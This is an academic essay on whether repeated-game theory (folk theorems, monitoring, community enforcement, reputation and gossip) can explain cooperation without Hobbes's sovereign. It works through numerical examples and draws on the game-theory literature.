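As the previous section noted, permanent war remains an equilibrium of the repeated game however patient people are. Rasmusen (1992) summarises the folk theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes, so we can't conclude from the theorem that people in the state of nature will cooperate.

The peaceful equilibria needn't be fair, either. Suppose A and B both cooperate in even rounds, but in odd rounds A defects and B cooperates anyway, as a kind of tribute. When δ = 0.9, B's discounted payoff from the start of a tribute round is about 14.2, compared with 10 from refusing and fighting forever, so B keeps cooperating. The arrangement holds without a sovereign, though B might well want one to make the terms fairer.

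One reply is that patient people have good reason to try cooperating even if they are pessimistic. Suppose that A thinks B will either play the grim trigger or always defect. If A tries the grim trigger and B always defects, A loses only 1, in the first round. If B is also playing the grim trigger, A gains a long partnership. With the usual payoffs, trying it is worthwhile under these conditions:

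| δ | Chance that B is playing the grim trigger must be at least |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

At the threshold of 0.5, peace is an equilibrium only in the sense that people who are certain others will keep it have no reason to break it. At 0.9, people have reason to start keeping the peace even if they think there is only a small chance that others will.

But the confidence A needs depends heavily on the payoff from being betrayed, which doesn't appear in the formula for the threshold. If that payoff is −99 instead of 0, A needs to be about 86 per cent confident even when δ = 0.9. Hobbes's people fear a betrayal this bad, so a low threshold for keeping the peace does little to reassure someone deciding whether to disarm first.

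Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, offer a different reply for games of common interest, in which one outcome is better for both players than any other. They suppose that each player sees a small chance that the other is following a fixed strategy with limited memory. If the game repeats many times, equilibria without randomisation exist, and all of them give payoffs close to the best outcome. Moehler's assurance game is a game of common interest, since mutual peace gives both players their highest payoff, but the prisoner's dilemma isn't, because each player does best by exploiting the other. So if Moehler is right about the state of nature, the problem of many equilibria may be less serious, at least for two people who meet often and survive their first mistakes.

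People can also talk, so if they see that one equilibrium is better for everyone, they could agree to play it. They would need no enforcer once they expected each other to follow it. This is probably the most natural reply, but as we discuss below, it creates a problem for the threats.

### If the players know when the game will end

With a known last round, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma unravels from the end (see the previous section). Not knowing when they will die doesn't help the players much, because if everyone is sure that the game will be over within 200 years, there is a last possible round, and the same reasoning works backwards from there.

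A slight doubt about the other player can stop it. Fudenberg and Maskin suppose that each player has a small probability ε of being "crazy", meaning that they play the grim trigger whether or not it is in their interest. A sane player has n rounds left, including the current one.

- Defecting now yields at most 5, and then 1 per round, for a total of n + 4.
- Playing the grim trigger yields 3n if the other player is crazy. If not, the worst case is 0 now and 1 per round afterwards, for a total of n − 1.

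Cooperating is better on average if n is more than about 5/(2ε). If ε is 1 per cent, that is 250 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds even perfectly selfish players would cooperate for about the first 750. If ε is 10 per cent, they would cooperate until about 25 rounds from the end.

I find this a convincing answer to the unravelling argument, since hardly anyone is 99 per cent sure that a neighbour will act like a textbook egoist. But it doesn't make the previous problem any easier. Fudenberg and Maskin show that even a tiny probability of irrationality can produce any outcome the folk theorem allows in the endless game, depending on the kind of irrationality. To predict peace, we would need to know which kinds people suspect in each other.

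The answer is simpler for some games. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that when the one-round game has several equilibria, results like the folk theorem can hold even when players know which round is last. The assurance game has two equilibria, one of which is mutual peace. Players can therefore keep the peace in the last round, so cooperation need not unravel backward from it.

### Would the victim really go on punishing?

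Suppose A cheats B once. Under the grim trigger, both must then defect forever. A might reasonably suggest that they resume cooperating, since both would get 3 per round instead of 1, and if cooperation was credible before A cheated, it should still be credible. But if A can expect B to agree, A loses nothing by cheating.

Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that players who can negotiate a good equilibrium at the start can also renegotiate after someone cheats. Talking therefore makes peace harder to protect, even though it helps players choose it.

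An equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never leads to a situation that both players like less than another situation it could lead to. The grim trigger fails this test because both players prefer the original cooperation to the punishment. But another punishment in the prisoner's dilemma passes. After A cheats, A has to cooperate for a while as B defects. B gets 5 per round during this punishment, so B doesn't want to forgive A early.

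With our payoffs, one round of this punishment is enough if δ is at least 2/3. A gained 2 by cheating and loses 3 in the next round by getting 0 instead of 3. A accepts the punishment, which works like compensation, because refusing would gain only 1 and would delay the return to cooperation. Farrell and Maskin prove that in their version of the prisoner's dilemma, sufficiently patient players can use this kind of punishment to sustain every outcome covered by the folk theorem.

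Renegotiation rules out more outcomes in some other games. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, Farrell and Maskin find that it rules out everything except the payoffs of the one-round equilibrium. They also consider only two players. Compensation is a plausible punishment for an unpaid debt, but in a war it would mean standing undefended in front of someone you have just attacked, and Hobbes thought that no covenant could oblige anyone to do that. A cheat in the state of nature would want to pay in goods, such as cattle, and would want assurance that the victim would not punish him further.

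### The sovereign as one of the equilibria

The folk theorem can apply under a sovereign too, because the sovereign's subjects and guards deal with each other repeatedly and no outside power makes them do their jobs. Iain McLean, in *The Social Contract in Leviathan and the Prisoner's Dilemma Supergame* (1981), treated the agreement to obey a sovereign as a prisoner's dilemma and asked whether repetition could solve it.

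Suppose a member of one of the ten families has the job of naming offenders, and everyone else is meant to help seize whatever the offender owes. Anyone who refuses to help is named next. If helping costs 1 today and being named costs 4 in the next round, helping is worthwhile whenever δ is at least 0.25, if the others are expected to help too. The person naming offenders needs no special strength. This is essentially Fudenberg and Maskin's method of making punishers punish, with one person choosing the target.

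A self-enforcing sovereign, like any self-enforcing agreement, has to be an equilibrium of the repeated game people are already playing. The folk theorem therefore applies to governments as well as to stateless villages.

This weakens Hobbes's claim that people who could keep the peace without a common power would not need one. A group able to reward and punish past conduct could sustain either Taylor's night watch or a ruler, and it might do better with the ruler if that arrangement requires less patience or works among more people. The same ability could equally sustain a bad ruler. B's tribute to A is also an equilibrium, and a sovereign who takes nearly everything may survive as long as each subject expects the others to keep obeying.

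## What if people cannot see who cheated?

A village can punish a cheat only if it notices the cheating and has some idea who did it. The previous section assumed both, because its players see everything the others do. Real people often see less. A family whose share of the harvest comes up short may not know whether the neighbour held grain back or mice got into the store, and families across the valley may never hear about the shortfall.

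Game theorists call what players learn about past actions *monitoring*. To show the loss from imperfect monitoring, we can score mutual defection as 0 and mutual cooperation as 1 per round. On this scale, a player who exploits a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma used so far gets 2, and the victim gets −0.5.

### False alarms

Suppose two neighbours follow the grim trigger, but in 5 per cent of the rounds in which both cooperate, both see false evidence that someone cheated. Cooperation then has only a 95 per cent chance of continuing after each round, so its value is V = 1 + 0.95δV, or V = 1/(1 − 0.95δ). At δ = 0.9 this is about 6.9, compared with 10 without false alarms, so the neighbours lose almost a third of the value of peace even though neither cheats.

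Agents can do better with temporary punishment. If real cheating triggers an alarm half the time, four rounds of mutual defection after each alarm are enough to deter it, and cooperation is worth about 8.7. If real cheating always triggers an alarm, two rounds are enough, and cooperation is worth 9.2.

Edward Green and Robert Porter used this idea in 1984 to explain price wars. Firms in a cartel may see only the market price, and a low price could mean that a member sold too much or that customers bought less. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so the firms know that a low price came from weak demand. They still have to respond with a price war, because cheating would be safe if they ignored low prices.

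More patience doesn't remove this loss. In the example where cheating raises the alarm half the time, the alarm also sounds in 5 per cent of rounds when everyone is honest, so cheating makes it 45 percentage points more likely. To outweigh the gain of 1 from cheating, each alarm must therefore reduce every player's payoff by at least 1/0.45, or about 2.2. The false alarms leave honest players with at most 0.89 per round, however patient they are. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) notes that punishing everyone alike is inefficient at any discount factor when monitoring is noisy.

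The neighbours can avoid this waste if the evidence points to one person. Suppose suspicion can fall on each neighbour separately, and a suspect must give the other neighbour cattle worth about 2.5 in the next round. This deters cheating at δ = 0.9. Both neighbours are falsely accused equally often, so the payments cancel out over time and cooperation keeps its full value of 10. A falsely accused neighbour would rather pay than lose the relationship.

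Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a general version in 1994. If public evidence can distinguish one player's deviations from another's, sufficiently patient players can get close to any feasible outcome that everyone prefers to the one-round equilibrium. They shift future payoffs between players, as with the cattle here, so very little is wasted.

### When each player sees something different

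Now suppose that only A sees the sign that B cheated. A was 99 per cent sure that B would cooperate, and the sign appears after half of betrayals and 5 per cent of honest rounds. After seeing it, A should think there is about a 9 per cent chance that B cheated. B does not know that A saw the sign, so if A punishes, B will probably conclude that A has started cheating. A would often do better not to punish, but if B knows that A won't, B can cheat safely.

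With public evidence, both players know when a punishment has begun and when it will end, but with private evidence each has to guess what the other has seen and what the other thinks they have seen. One solution is to use strategies that make each player indifferent between punishing and forgiving, whatever the other has seen, so that neither needs to guess.

Sugaya proved a general folk theorem for private monitoring, published in 2022. The theorem requires that signals can identify deviations and that every signal is possible whatever the players do (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky 2020, *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*). So private evidence does not rule out cooperation among very patient players.

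These strategies may be too delicate for real people, though. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) shows that essentially none of the equilibria built on this kind of indifference is evolutionarily stable, because small changes in how opponents behave can upset them. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies strategies that remain optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors. If the players' private signals are independent given their actions, the only such strategies in the prisoner's dilemma are to defect in every round. Cooperation then depends on tuning the strategy to the players' exact patience, and people rarely know their neighbours' discount factors precisely.

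### Contagion among strangers

In a large group, people may not know whom they are dealing with. Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) studies a community whose members pair off at random every round to play the prisoner's dilemma. They don't recognise their partners, and they see only what happens in their own pair.

A victim who can't identify the cheat later can still punish the whole community. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023), a set of university lecture notes, describes a contagion strategy in which people cooperate until they see any defection, then defect against everyone they meet. Their new victims do the same, and the defection eventually spreads back to the original cheat.

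Defection takes time to spread. Each defector meets one person per round, so the number of defectors can at most double, and a single cheat needs at least ten rounds to end all cooperation in a community of 1,024 people. In practice the spread is slower because defectors increasingly meet each other. About 63 per cent of people have stopped cooperating after ten rounds, and about 98 per cent after twelve.

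Suppose, as an approximation, that the cheat meets only cooperators for ten rounds, getting 2 per round, and only defectors after that, getting nothing. An honest person gets 1 per round forever. Honesty is at least as good as cheating if δ¹⁰ is at least 1/2, so δ must be at least about 0.93. Two neighbours who meet every round need a δ of only 0.5. In a community of about a million, cooperation takes twenty rounds to break down and the threshold is about 0.97. The patience required rises slowly with the size of the group, provided that victims carry out the threat.

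A victim of cheating may prefer to keep cooperating, because this slows the breakdown and can let the victim benefit from other people's cooperation for longer. Patience strengthens this incentive, even though it also deters people from cheating in the first place. Suppose that the gain from exploiting a cooperator is only 0.5 instead of 1. In a community of 1,024 with δ = 0.99, a victim who keeps cooperating for one more round loses 0.5 immediately, but the delay is worth about 0.57. The victim therefore keeps cooperating, and the threat fails. At δ = 0.95, the delay is worth only about 0.41, so the victim would stop cooperating and spread the breakdown.

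Kandori's answer was to assume that anyone who cooperates with a defector loses a lot, which makes victims defect in self-defence. Pei points out that this loss must become implausibly large as the community grows. Glenn Ellison found a better answer in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). In his model, a public lottery each round occasionally triggers an amnesty, after which everyone cooperates again. If δ = 0.99, a 4 per cent chance of amnesty each round gives people the same incentives to punish as δ = 0.95 would without amnesties.

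Ellison also showed how to manage without a lottery. Suppose the community holds a market five days a week and treats each day's market as a separate game, so that a trader who is cheated on a Monday retaliates only on Mondays. The next Monday is five rounds away, so a discount factor of 0.99 per round becomes 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, from one Monday to the next.

Amnesties also matter because people make mistakes. Under Kandori's strategy, one accidental defection eventually ends all cooperation. If each person slips once in 10,000 rounds, a community of 1,024 will have its first slip after about ten rounds on average. A 4 per cent chance of amnesty would help, but even if everyone followed the strategy, cooperation would prevail only about half the time. Ellison showed that cooperation survives rare mistakes, but how rare they must be depends on the size of the community. *Noise Tolerant Community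 Enforcement* finds that a contagion strategy with random punishment is still the best within a broad class of equilibria, though the strategy's value falls as mistakes become more common or cheating more tempting.

Another limitation of contagion is that it relies on punishment benefiting the punisher. In the prisoner's dilemma, a victim who defects gets a higher payoff right away. Pei contrasts this with a market in which a buyer gets 1 from an honest seller and nothing from staying home. If a buyer has been cheated by one seller but believes that nearly all the others are still honest, the buyer loses by refusing to buy. Hunting down a robber is more like refusing to buy, because it leaves the punisher worse off.

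### Cooperation without names, records or talk

Deb and colleagues prove a folk theorem for anonymous random matching that doesn't rely on contagion. Sufficiently patient players can achieve the same payoffs they could if everyone's identity and actions became public after every round. They need only their own memories and a shared count of the rounds, without records, conversation or a public lottery.

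The players communicate through their moves. They divide time into long blocks and take turns sending messages. To send a 1, a player uses action A for many rounds and then action B for equally many. To send a 0, the player reverses the order. The others play B throughout, so anyone who meets the sender in both halves can read the message. If someone tries to interfere, the others will usually notice that the pattern is wrong, which leads to punishment.

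After a stretch of ordinary play, a player picks one of the past rounds at random and the others report what they saw in it. Their combined reports reveal what any remaining player did. For example, if everyone else cooperated but one of them met a defector, the remaining player must have defected. Nobody knows in advance which round will be picked, so cheating in any round could be discovered. As in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, the group later rewards those who punish.

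Deb and colleagues assume an even number of players, at least four, who share a discount factor and play a symmetric game. Every pairing must be possible each round, and the possible payoffs must vary enough for the group to reward its members separately. Most importantly, the result fixes the size of the group first and then assumes players are patient enough for a group of that size. In a group of 1,024, a sender needs about 7,700 rounds on average to meet everyone at least once, so a single yes-or-no message takes more than 15,000 rounds. Players must care about payoffs well beyond those 15,000 rounds.

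Deb and colleagues call the construction "much too complicated" to describe real behaviour and present it as a benchmark. But it shows that cooperation among anonymous people is possible in principle, so anyone who argues that courts, guilds or rulers help strangers cooperate must show that people are impatient or that these institutions make cooperation simpler and sturdier.

### A few people who always defect

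Everyone in that model is rational and knows that everyone else is. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, suppose instead that some players always defect and that nobody knows exactly how many. They find that cooperation almost disappears in a large anonymous group, however patient the other players are.

In a group of a million people, each with a 1 per cent chance of being an always-defector, there will be about 10,000 always-defectors, give or take a hundred. If a rational player starts copying them, the group sees exactly what it would have seen with one more always-defector. Since 10,001 is almost as likely as 10,000, the group's behaviour can't depend much on the difference. The copier therefore loses almost nothing from the group's reaction, and a defector earns more than a cooperator in every round. If cooperation were common, rational players would gain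 by copying the defectors, so cooperation must be rare in equilibrium.

Applied to the payoffs used here, their theorem gives the following upper limits on cooperation when 1 per cent of people always defect:

| People in the group | Expected always-defectors | Most often that the others can cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 24% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2% |

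These limits apply even if δ is 0.999999. In the folk theorem of Deb and colleagues, by contrast, patience can always make up for the size of the group. Both results concern strangers who meet at random, but only the limits assume that the players might include an unknown number of people who never cooperate. The number has to be uncertain, because if everyone knew there were exactly ten, an eleventh defector would be evidence of cheating, and the theorem behind the limits would not apply.

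The theorem is also of little use for villages, because if a group expects only one always-defector, the limit is above 100 per cent and rules nothing out. Contagion would still fail to sustain cooperation there, as Ellison recognised, since one person who always defects keeps setting it off, but the group might find another way to cooperate.

This is a more serious problem for large stateless groups than impatience or noise. Few people would deny that a population of a million contains a few thousand who will cheat whatever the consequences. The assumption of anonymity is more doubtful, since people usually recognise at least some of those they deal with.

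Recognizing one's partners is not always enough to sustain cooperation. In an earlier paper, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), Sugaya and Wolitzky let players see who their partners are. Cooperation still fails when (1 − δ)√N is large, where N is the number of people, because partners meet too rarely to build up a history. With a million people and δ = 0.99, this expression equals 10. A community can split into smaller groups, but its members then give up some gains from trade. In *Communication and Community Enforcement* (2020), Sugaya and Wolitzky find that letting partners talk makes cooperation possible in a setting where it otherwise is not. Gossip and records, the subject of the next section, can therefore be necessary for cooperation.

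Paying people to cooperate may not be enough either. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, consider a large group that can treat each member differently but includes some who never contribute to a shared good. Voluntary provision fails even if the group can direct money to contributors, but it becomes possible if the group can impose penalties that non-contributors can't refuse. That power is much closer to what Hobbes wanted from a sovereign.

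### Trading patience against information

Most folk theorems fix the quality of the evidence and show that enough patience makes cooperation possible. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, ask how much patience a given quality of evidence requires. They prove that in any equilibrium, for any way a player might deviate,

gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

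Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals, and payoff variance measures how much a player's payoffs vary during play. Future payoffs must depend on the signals to deter cheating. If the signals are only weak evidence of cheating, payoffs must change a lot in response to them, but there is a limit to how much payoffs can vary.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1, exploiting a cooperator pays 2 and the victim gets −1. Each player's action produces a report that is correct with a fixed probability. The inequality implies these upper limits on how often both players can cooperate:

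| Reports are correct | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 79% | 98% | over 99% |
| 55% of the time | 48% | 91% | 99% |
| 51% of the time | 3% | 28% | 80% |

The table shows the limits that Sugaya and Wolitzky's inequality implies. The formula they print is stricter than the inequality supports, and gives zero instead of 48 per cent when reports are 55 per cent accurate and δ = 0.9. When reports are barely better than guesses and their advantage over a coin toss is halved, 1 − δ must be about a quarter as large to allow the same amount of cooperation.

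The inequality holds whether the signals are public or private, even if a neutral mediator collects them all and privately advises each player what to do. A ruler who only pooled what the subjects already knew and advised them well would face the same limits. To do better, the ruler would have to find out more or change the payoffs.

The converse is also nearly true. If everyone sees separate evidence about each player, and no signal is extremely rare, a folk theorem holds once detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ.

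### Singling people out

David Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people can't, because each of the two sees that the whole project ends if he fails to do his part. Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2026 paper turns this into a theorem about the number of players.

Without mistakes, the size of the group might not matter, because an alarm that sounds whenever anyone shirks would be enough to keep any number of people working. But if everyone sometimes fails through bad luck, the information needed to support cooperation grows in proportion to the number of people. Cooperation is impossible when (1 − δ)N/C is large, where C is the most that the public evidence can reveal about what everyone did.

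The patience that cooperation requires therefore depends on what people can observe. If they see only the state of a shared fishing ground, they learn no more about a thousand fishers than about ten, so C stays roughly fixed and 1 − δ must shrink in proportion as the group grows. If the group inspects each boat's catch, C grows with the number of boats, and the required patience need not increase much. But Rutten (1997), in *Anarchy, Order, and the Law*, warns that the cost of gathering and spreading information about everyone's conduct could consume all the gains from cooperation.

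Punishing the whole group does not work when the group is large. Suppose a project is worth 1 per round to each member, a shirker gains another 1, and the only punishment is to abandon the project for good. Contributors fail 5 per cent of the time by accident, shirkers always fail, and the members see only the total number of failures. If they abandon the project too readily, the losses from false alarms exceed its value, so they must tolerate failures until the number reaches about twice the average.

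In a group of 100, this means giving up after ten failures in a round, which happens by accident about 3 per cent of the time, and members need a δ above 0.996. In a group of 1,000, the threshold is a hundred failures, which happens by accident about once in ten billion rounds. One more shirker is so unlikely to bring the count to a hundred that the threat deters only people whose δ is within one ten-billionth of 1. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the patience required for collective punishment grows roughly exponentially with the size of the group.

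Suppose instead that the members audit a random tenth of the group each round and fine anyone who has failed. A fine of about 10.5 deters shirking and costs an honest member only about 0.05 per round on average. Members would rather pay it than face expulsion if δ is above about 0.92. The same fine works for 100 people or 100,000, though the number of audits must grow with the group. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that random audits use limited information almost as well as possible.

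They point out that large groups in practice seem to target individuals. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers organises more than 7,000 producers, who make over 90 per cent of Canada's maple syrup. It monitors their sales and can search a suspected cheat's sugar shack, impound the syrup and impose fines. Their compliance doesn't depend on fear that one cheat will start a price war. But the federation has the government's approval and can take offenders to court, so it doesn't show that 7,000 people could set up such a system on their own.

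## When can reputation take the enforcer's place?

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes answers an imaginary Foole who thinks that breaking a covenant is sometimes reasonable. The Foole asks why he should perform after the other side has. By then he has what he bargained for, so keeping his word means giving something up for no apparent gain. His question doesn't concern covenants in which neither side has performed, which Hobbes already counts as void.

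Hobbes replies to the Foole that nobody survives alone, and that no group formed for defence would knowingly admit or keep a man who breaks his covenants. The Foole could stay only if the others were wrong about him, and he can't reasonably count on that.

David Hume describes a similar problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). One farmer's corn is ripe today and a neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. The neighbour expects no help tomorrow, even in return for helping today, so neither helps the other and both lose their harvests. Hume answers that someone who breaks a promise faces "the penalty of never being trusted again".

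Both replies rely on neighbours refusing to deal with a cheat, whereas Hobbes elsewhere relies on a sovereign to punish the cheat. The threat of refusal can deter someone who will never meet the victim again, but only if other people find out who cheated and act on it.

### A covenant that anyone can refuse

Vanderschraaf (2007), in *Covenants and reputations*, studies these conditions with a Covenant Game. Members of a community meet in changing pairs, and each can perform, double-cross the other, or boycott, which means refusing to make a covenant at all. These are the payoffs in Vanderschraaf's simulations, with A's first:

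| | B performs | B double-crosses | B boycotts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A performs** | 1, 1 | −2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A double-crosses** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **A boycotts** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In a single meeting, each player expects a double-cross and boycotts. If everyone reasons like the Foole, he has nobody to cheat.

The option to boycott also makes offences easier to recognise. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma people punish by defecting, so a bystander who sees a defection can't tell whether it was cheating or punishment for cheating. In the Covenant Game people punish by staying away, and a double-cross is always an offence.

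Vanderschraaf's "Humean" strategy is to perform with innocent partners and boycott guilty ones. People become guilty by failing to perform with an innocent partner, or by making a covenant with a guilty one. Let b be the gain from cheating (1 in the table), m the chance of finding a partner in any round, and q the chance that the whole community learns of an offence. Honesty is then an equilibrium if

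δ ≥ (1 + b − m)/(1 + b − m + qm).

When b and m are both 1, the threshold is 0.5 if every offence becomes public and 0.8 if a quarter of them do. If none do, the threshold is 1, which no discount factor reaches, so reputation can't sustain honesty.

The formula slightly overstates the patience required when m is below 1, because it sets the value of honest dealing in the current round at m even though anyone with a chance to cheat has already found a partner. The exact threshold is b/(b + qm). If people find partners half the time and every offence becomes public, δ must be at least 0.67, rather than the formula's 0.75.

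The strategy needs common knowledge of who is guilty, so it isn't enough for several people to know. A public announcement can create that common knowledge, but a private warning can't. Suppose B cheats C, and A hears about it and boycotts B. If D hasn't heard, D sees A refuse an apparently innocent partner and counts A as guilty. Even C does better to keep dealing with B until the news is public.

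As in other repeated games, honesty is only one equilibrium among many, alongside universal boycott and arrangements in which some people tolerate occasional cheating. Mistakes are also a problem because guilt is permanent. If each person slips on average once in a thousand dealings, about half the community will be guilty after 700 dealings each. More forgiving strategies exist, but they require people to know when each offence happened as well as who committed it.

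### Two reasons to shun a cheat

In this model, a guilty person is no more likely to cheat than anyone else. An innocent person could safely make a covenant with a guilty one and gain 1, and refuses only because dealing with the guilty is an offence. Reputation here is a record that matters because everyone has come to treat it as a reason to boycott.

People also avoid a cheat because they expect him to cheat again. Reputation in this sense is a belief about someone's hidden type, and nobody has to enforce the boycott because each person gains by avoiding a likely cheat. Hobbes's reply to the Foole contains some of this reasoning. He writes that a man who breaks his covenant "declareth that he thinks he may with reason do so", which means others can expect him to break another.

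A small doubt about a player's type can sustain cooperation even when everyone knows which round is last, as with Fudenberg and Maskin's "crazy" players. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson had shown this for the prisoner's dilemma in 1982.

Suppose, as a one-sided example, that a trader will make 100 deals, each with a new partner who performs first and knows how all earlier deals went. Partners think there is a 1 per cent chance that the trader is conscientious and will always perform. With the payoffs in the table, a partner risks 2 to gain 1, and so deals only if the chance that the trader will perform is at least two-thirds.

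A selfish trader will cheat in the last deal, so the last partner must be at least 67 per cent sure that the trader is conscientious to go ahead. With two deals left, 44 per cent is enough, because a selfish trader might perform to protect the final deal. With k deals left, the requirement is (2/3)ᵏ, which first falls below 1 per cent when k is twelve. A selfish trader who doesn't discount the future will therefore perform in the first 88 of 100 deals, and may cheat after that.

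After 88 honest deals, partners still see a 1 per cent chance that the trader is conscientious, because both types would have honoured those deals. A single double-cross would reduce that chance to zero. A clean record can therefore be good evidence of what someone will do next even though it reveals little about what they would do if nobody were watching.

### Gossip and lies

Reputation of any kind works only if news of people's conduct spreads. Vanderschraaf adapts a simulation by Gaylord and D'Andria (1998) to test whether private conversation can spread it. About 1,750 people move around a grid of 2,500 squares that wraps around at the edges. In each round, everyone faces a random direction and moves forward if the next square is empty. Two people in adjacent squares who face each other play the Covenant Game. Half the people are Humeans and half are Fooles. Each Humean boycotts everyone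 on a personal blacklist and swaps lists with every partner.

When the Fooles always cheat but always tell the truth, gossip works well. The Humeans' average winnings rise steadily over 500 rounds, and the Fooles' gradually fall.

Vanderschraaf then makes the Fooles cheat only a third of the time and add their victims to their own blacklists. The victims' names then spread as if the victims had cheated. Humeans who believe the lists refuse to deal with the victims, so they never hear whom the victims would have accused. These Fooles do better than the Humeans throughout.

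This comparison changes both how often the Fooles cheat and whether they lie. Vanderschraaf reports no runs in which Fooles cheat occasionally and tell the truth, so it isn't clear how much of the damage comes from the lies. Restraint probably helps the Fooles on its own, because cheating a third of the time gives only about a third of their partners a reason to accuse them, rather than all of them. When lying Fooles cheated three-quarters of the time, they had lost their lead by round 600.

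Hobbes's warning to the Foole also holds best where most people already behave as he recommends. When a quarter of the people were lying Fooles who cheated a third of the time, the Humeans eventually overtook them, but when three-quarters were, the Humeans lost on average while the Fooles gained. Even Fooles who always cheated and never lied stayed ahead for 1,000 rounds when they made up 95 per cent of the population.

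Vanderschraaf's Humeans believe every name on every list, which makes them more gullible than most people. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent other people's. Players tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable. That protects them from slander but leaves them with only their own experience, so a cheat who keeps finding new partners has little to fear.

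### How much must a record contain?

Suppose instead that everyone carries a record that any partner can read. The simplest record lists only what its holder did. This is a problem when someone refuses to help a known cheat, because the refusal looks like any other on the record.

The problem is familiar from research on indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. Under image scoring, helping earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one, whoever the other person is. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) point out in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* that nobody then has a positive reason to help only people with good reputations, since a partner's reputation doesn't affect one's own future.

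The usual remedy is what *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls justified punishment, under which someone with a good reputation keeps it after refusing to help someone with a bad one. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight norms of this general kind, the "leading eight", that can maintain cooperation and keep out people who never help. But to judge a refusal, an observer must know the reputation of the person who was refused. That reputation depends on how the person treated others and on what reputations those others had, which in turn depended on earlier interactions.

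The regress can stop after one step. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) consider a very large population whose members die at random and are replaced by newcomers with blank records. If each record shows what its holder and each partner did, cooperation can be almost universal when lives are long and errors rare. People in good standing cooperate with each other, and both partners defect if either is in bad standing. A defection therefore counts as an offence only if the partner cooperated.

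Records that show only the holder's own actions support much less cooperation. Every recorded defection lowers the holder's future payoff by the same amount, whoever it was against. For people to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, this loss must be greater than the gain from defecting against a cooperator and smaller than the gain from defecting against a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with mutual cooperation scored as 1 and mutual defection as 0, these gains are 1 and 0.5, so no loss can meet both conditions. Clark and colleagues prove that universal defection is then the only strict equilibrium, meaning the only one in which anyone who acted differently would be worse off.

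Such records work better when betrayal does more harm to the victim. If the victim's payoff in the original table is −99 instead of 0, defecting against a defector avoids a loss of 50 on the new scale. A mark that lowers future payoffs by between 1 and 50 then deters people from defecting against cooperators but not against defectors. Cooperation can again be almost universal. In Clark and colleagues' solution, people one mark away from permanent disgrace must cooperate even with defectors. Fewer people then fall into disgrace, so the others have fewer defectors to punish and pick up fewer marks themselves.

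In their 2020 paper, Clark and colleagues also study a cruder system that counts defections and shuns anyone who reaches a limit. Errors gradually add marks to honest people's records, so a limit that is too low would shun them, while one that is too high would let newcomers cheat freely for a while. If defecting gains 0.5 against a cooperator and 2.5 against a defector, at most about 71 per cent of people can be in good standing when lives are long and errors rare. If defecting gains 1 or more against a cooperator, no limit can sustain cooperation.

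These systems also depend on people being unable to escape their records. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, find that if people can erase a record of their own actions, no strict equilibrium includes any cooperation. Cheating and then moving to another valley under a new name has much the same effect as erasing a record.

Someone must also record how people behave. Clark and colleagues suggest that people have no reason to lie about a partner's behaviour if the report doesn't affect their own record. That is plausible in a very large population, but Vanderschraaf's Fooles have a reason to lie because they gain by discrediting the people who could expose them.

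### When everyone keeps their own list

Even honest people may disagree about who deserves help, but the leading eight norms assume that they agree. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* likens this assumption to a central authority that watches everyone's behaviour and assigns reputations. A theory that starts from this assumption therefore can't explain how people manage without an authority.

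*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) models people who form their own opinions from observations that are sometimes wrong. Suppose A refuses to help B. C thinks B is bad and approves. D, who misread something B did earlier, thinks B is good and now thinks A is bad. C and D now disagree about A as well as B, and they may soon disagree about anyone who helps A. Under these conditions, most of the leading eight strategies fail to evolve, and the rest can't sustain full cooperation.

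Judging people more leniently doesn't solve this, because an observer who overlooks an offence also creates a disagreement with everyone who doesn't.

Some norms spread disagreement faster than others. *Stern judging* approves of people who help the good or refuse the bad, and disapproves of everyone else. Two observers who disagree about a recipient will therefore always disagree about anyone who helps or refuses that recipient. *Simple standing* disapproves only of refusing to help a good person, so those observers will still agree about anyone who helps. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) finds that simple standing can be stable when people judge privately, but stern judging can't.

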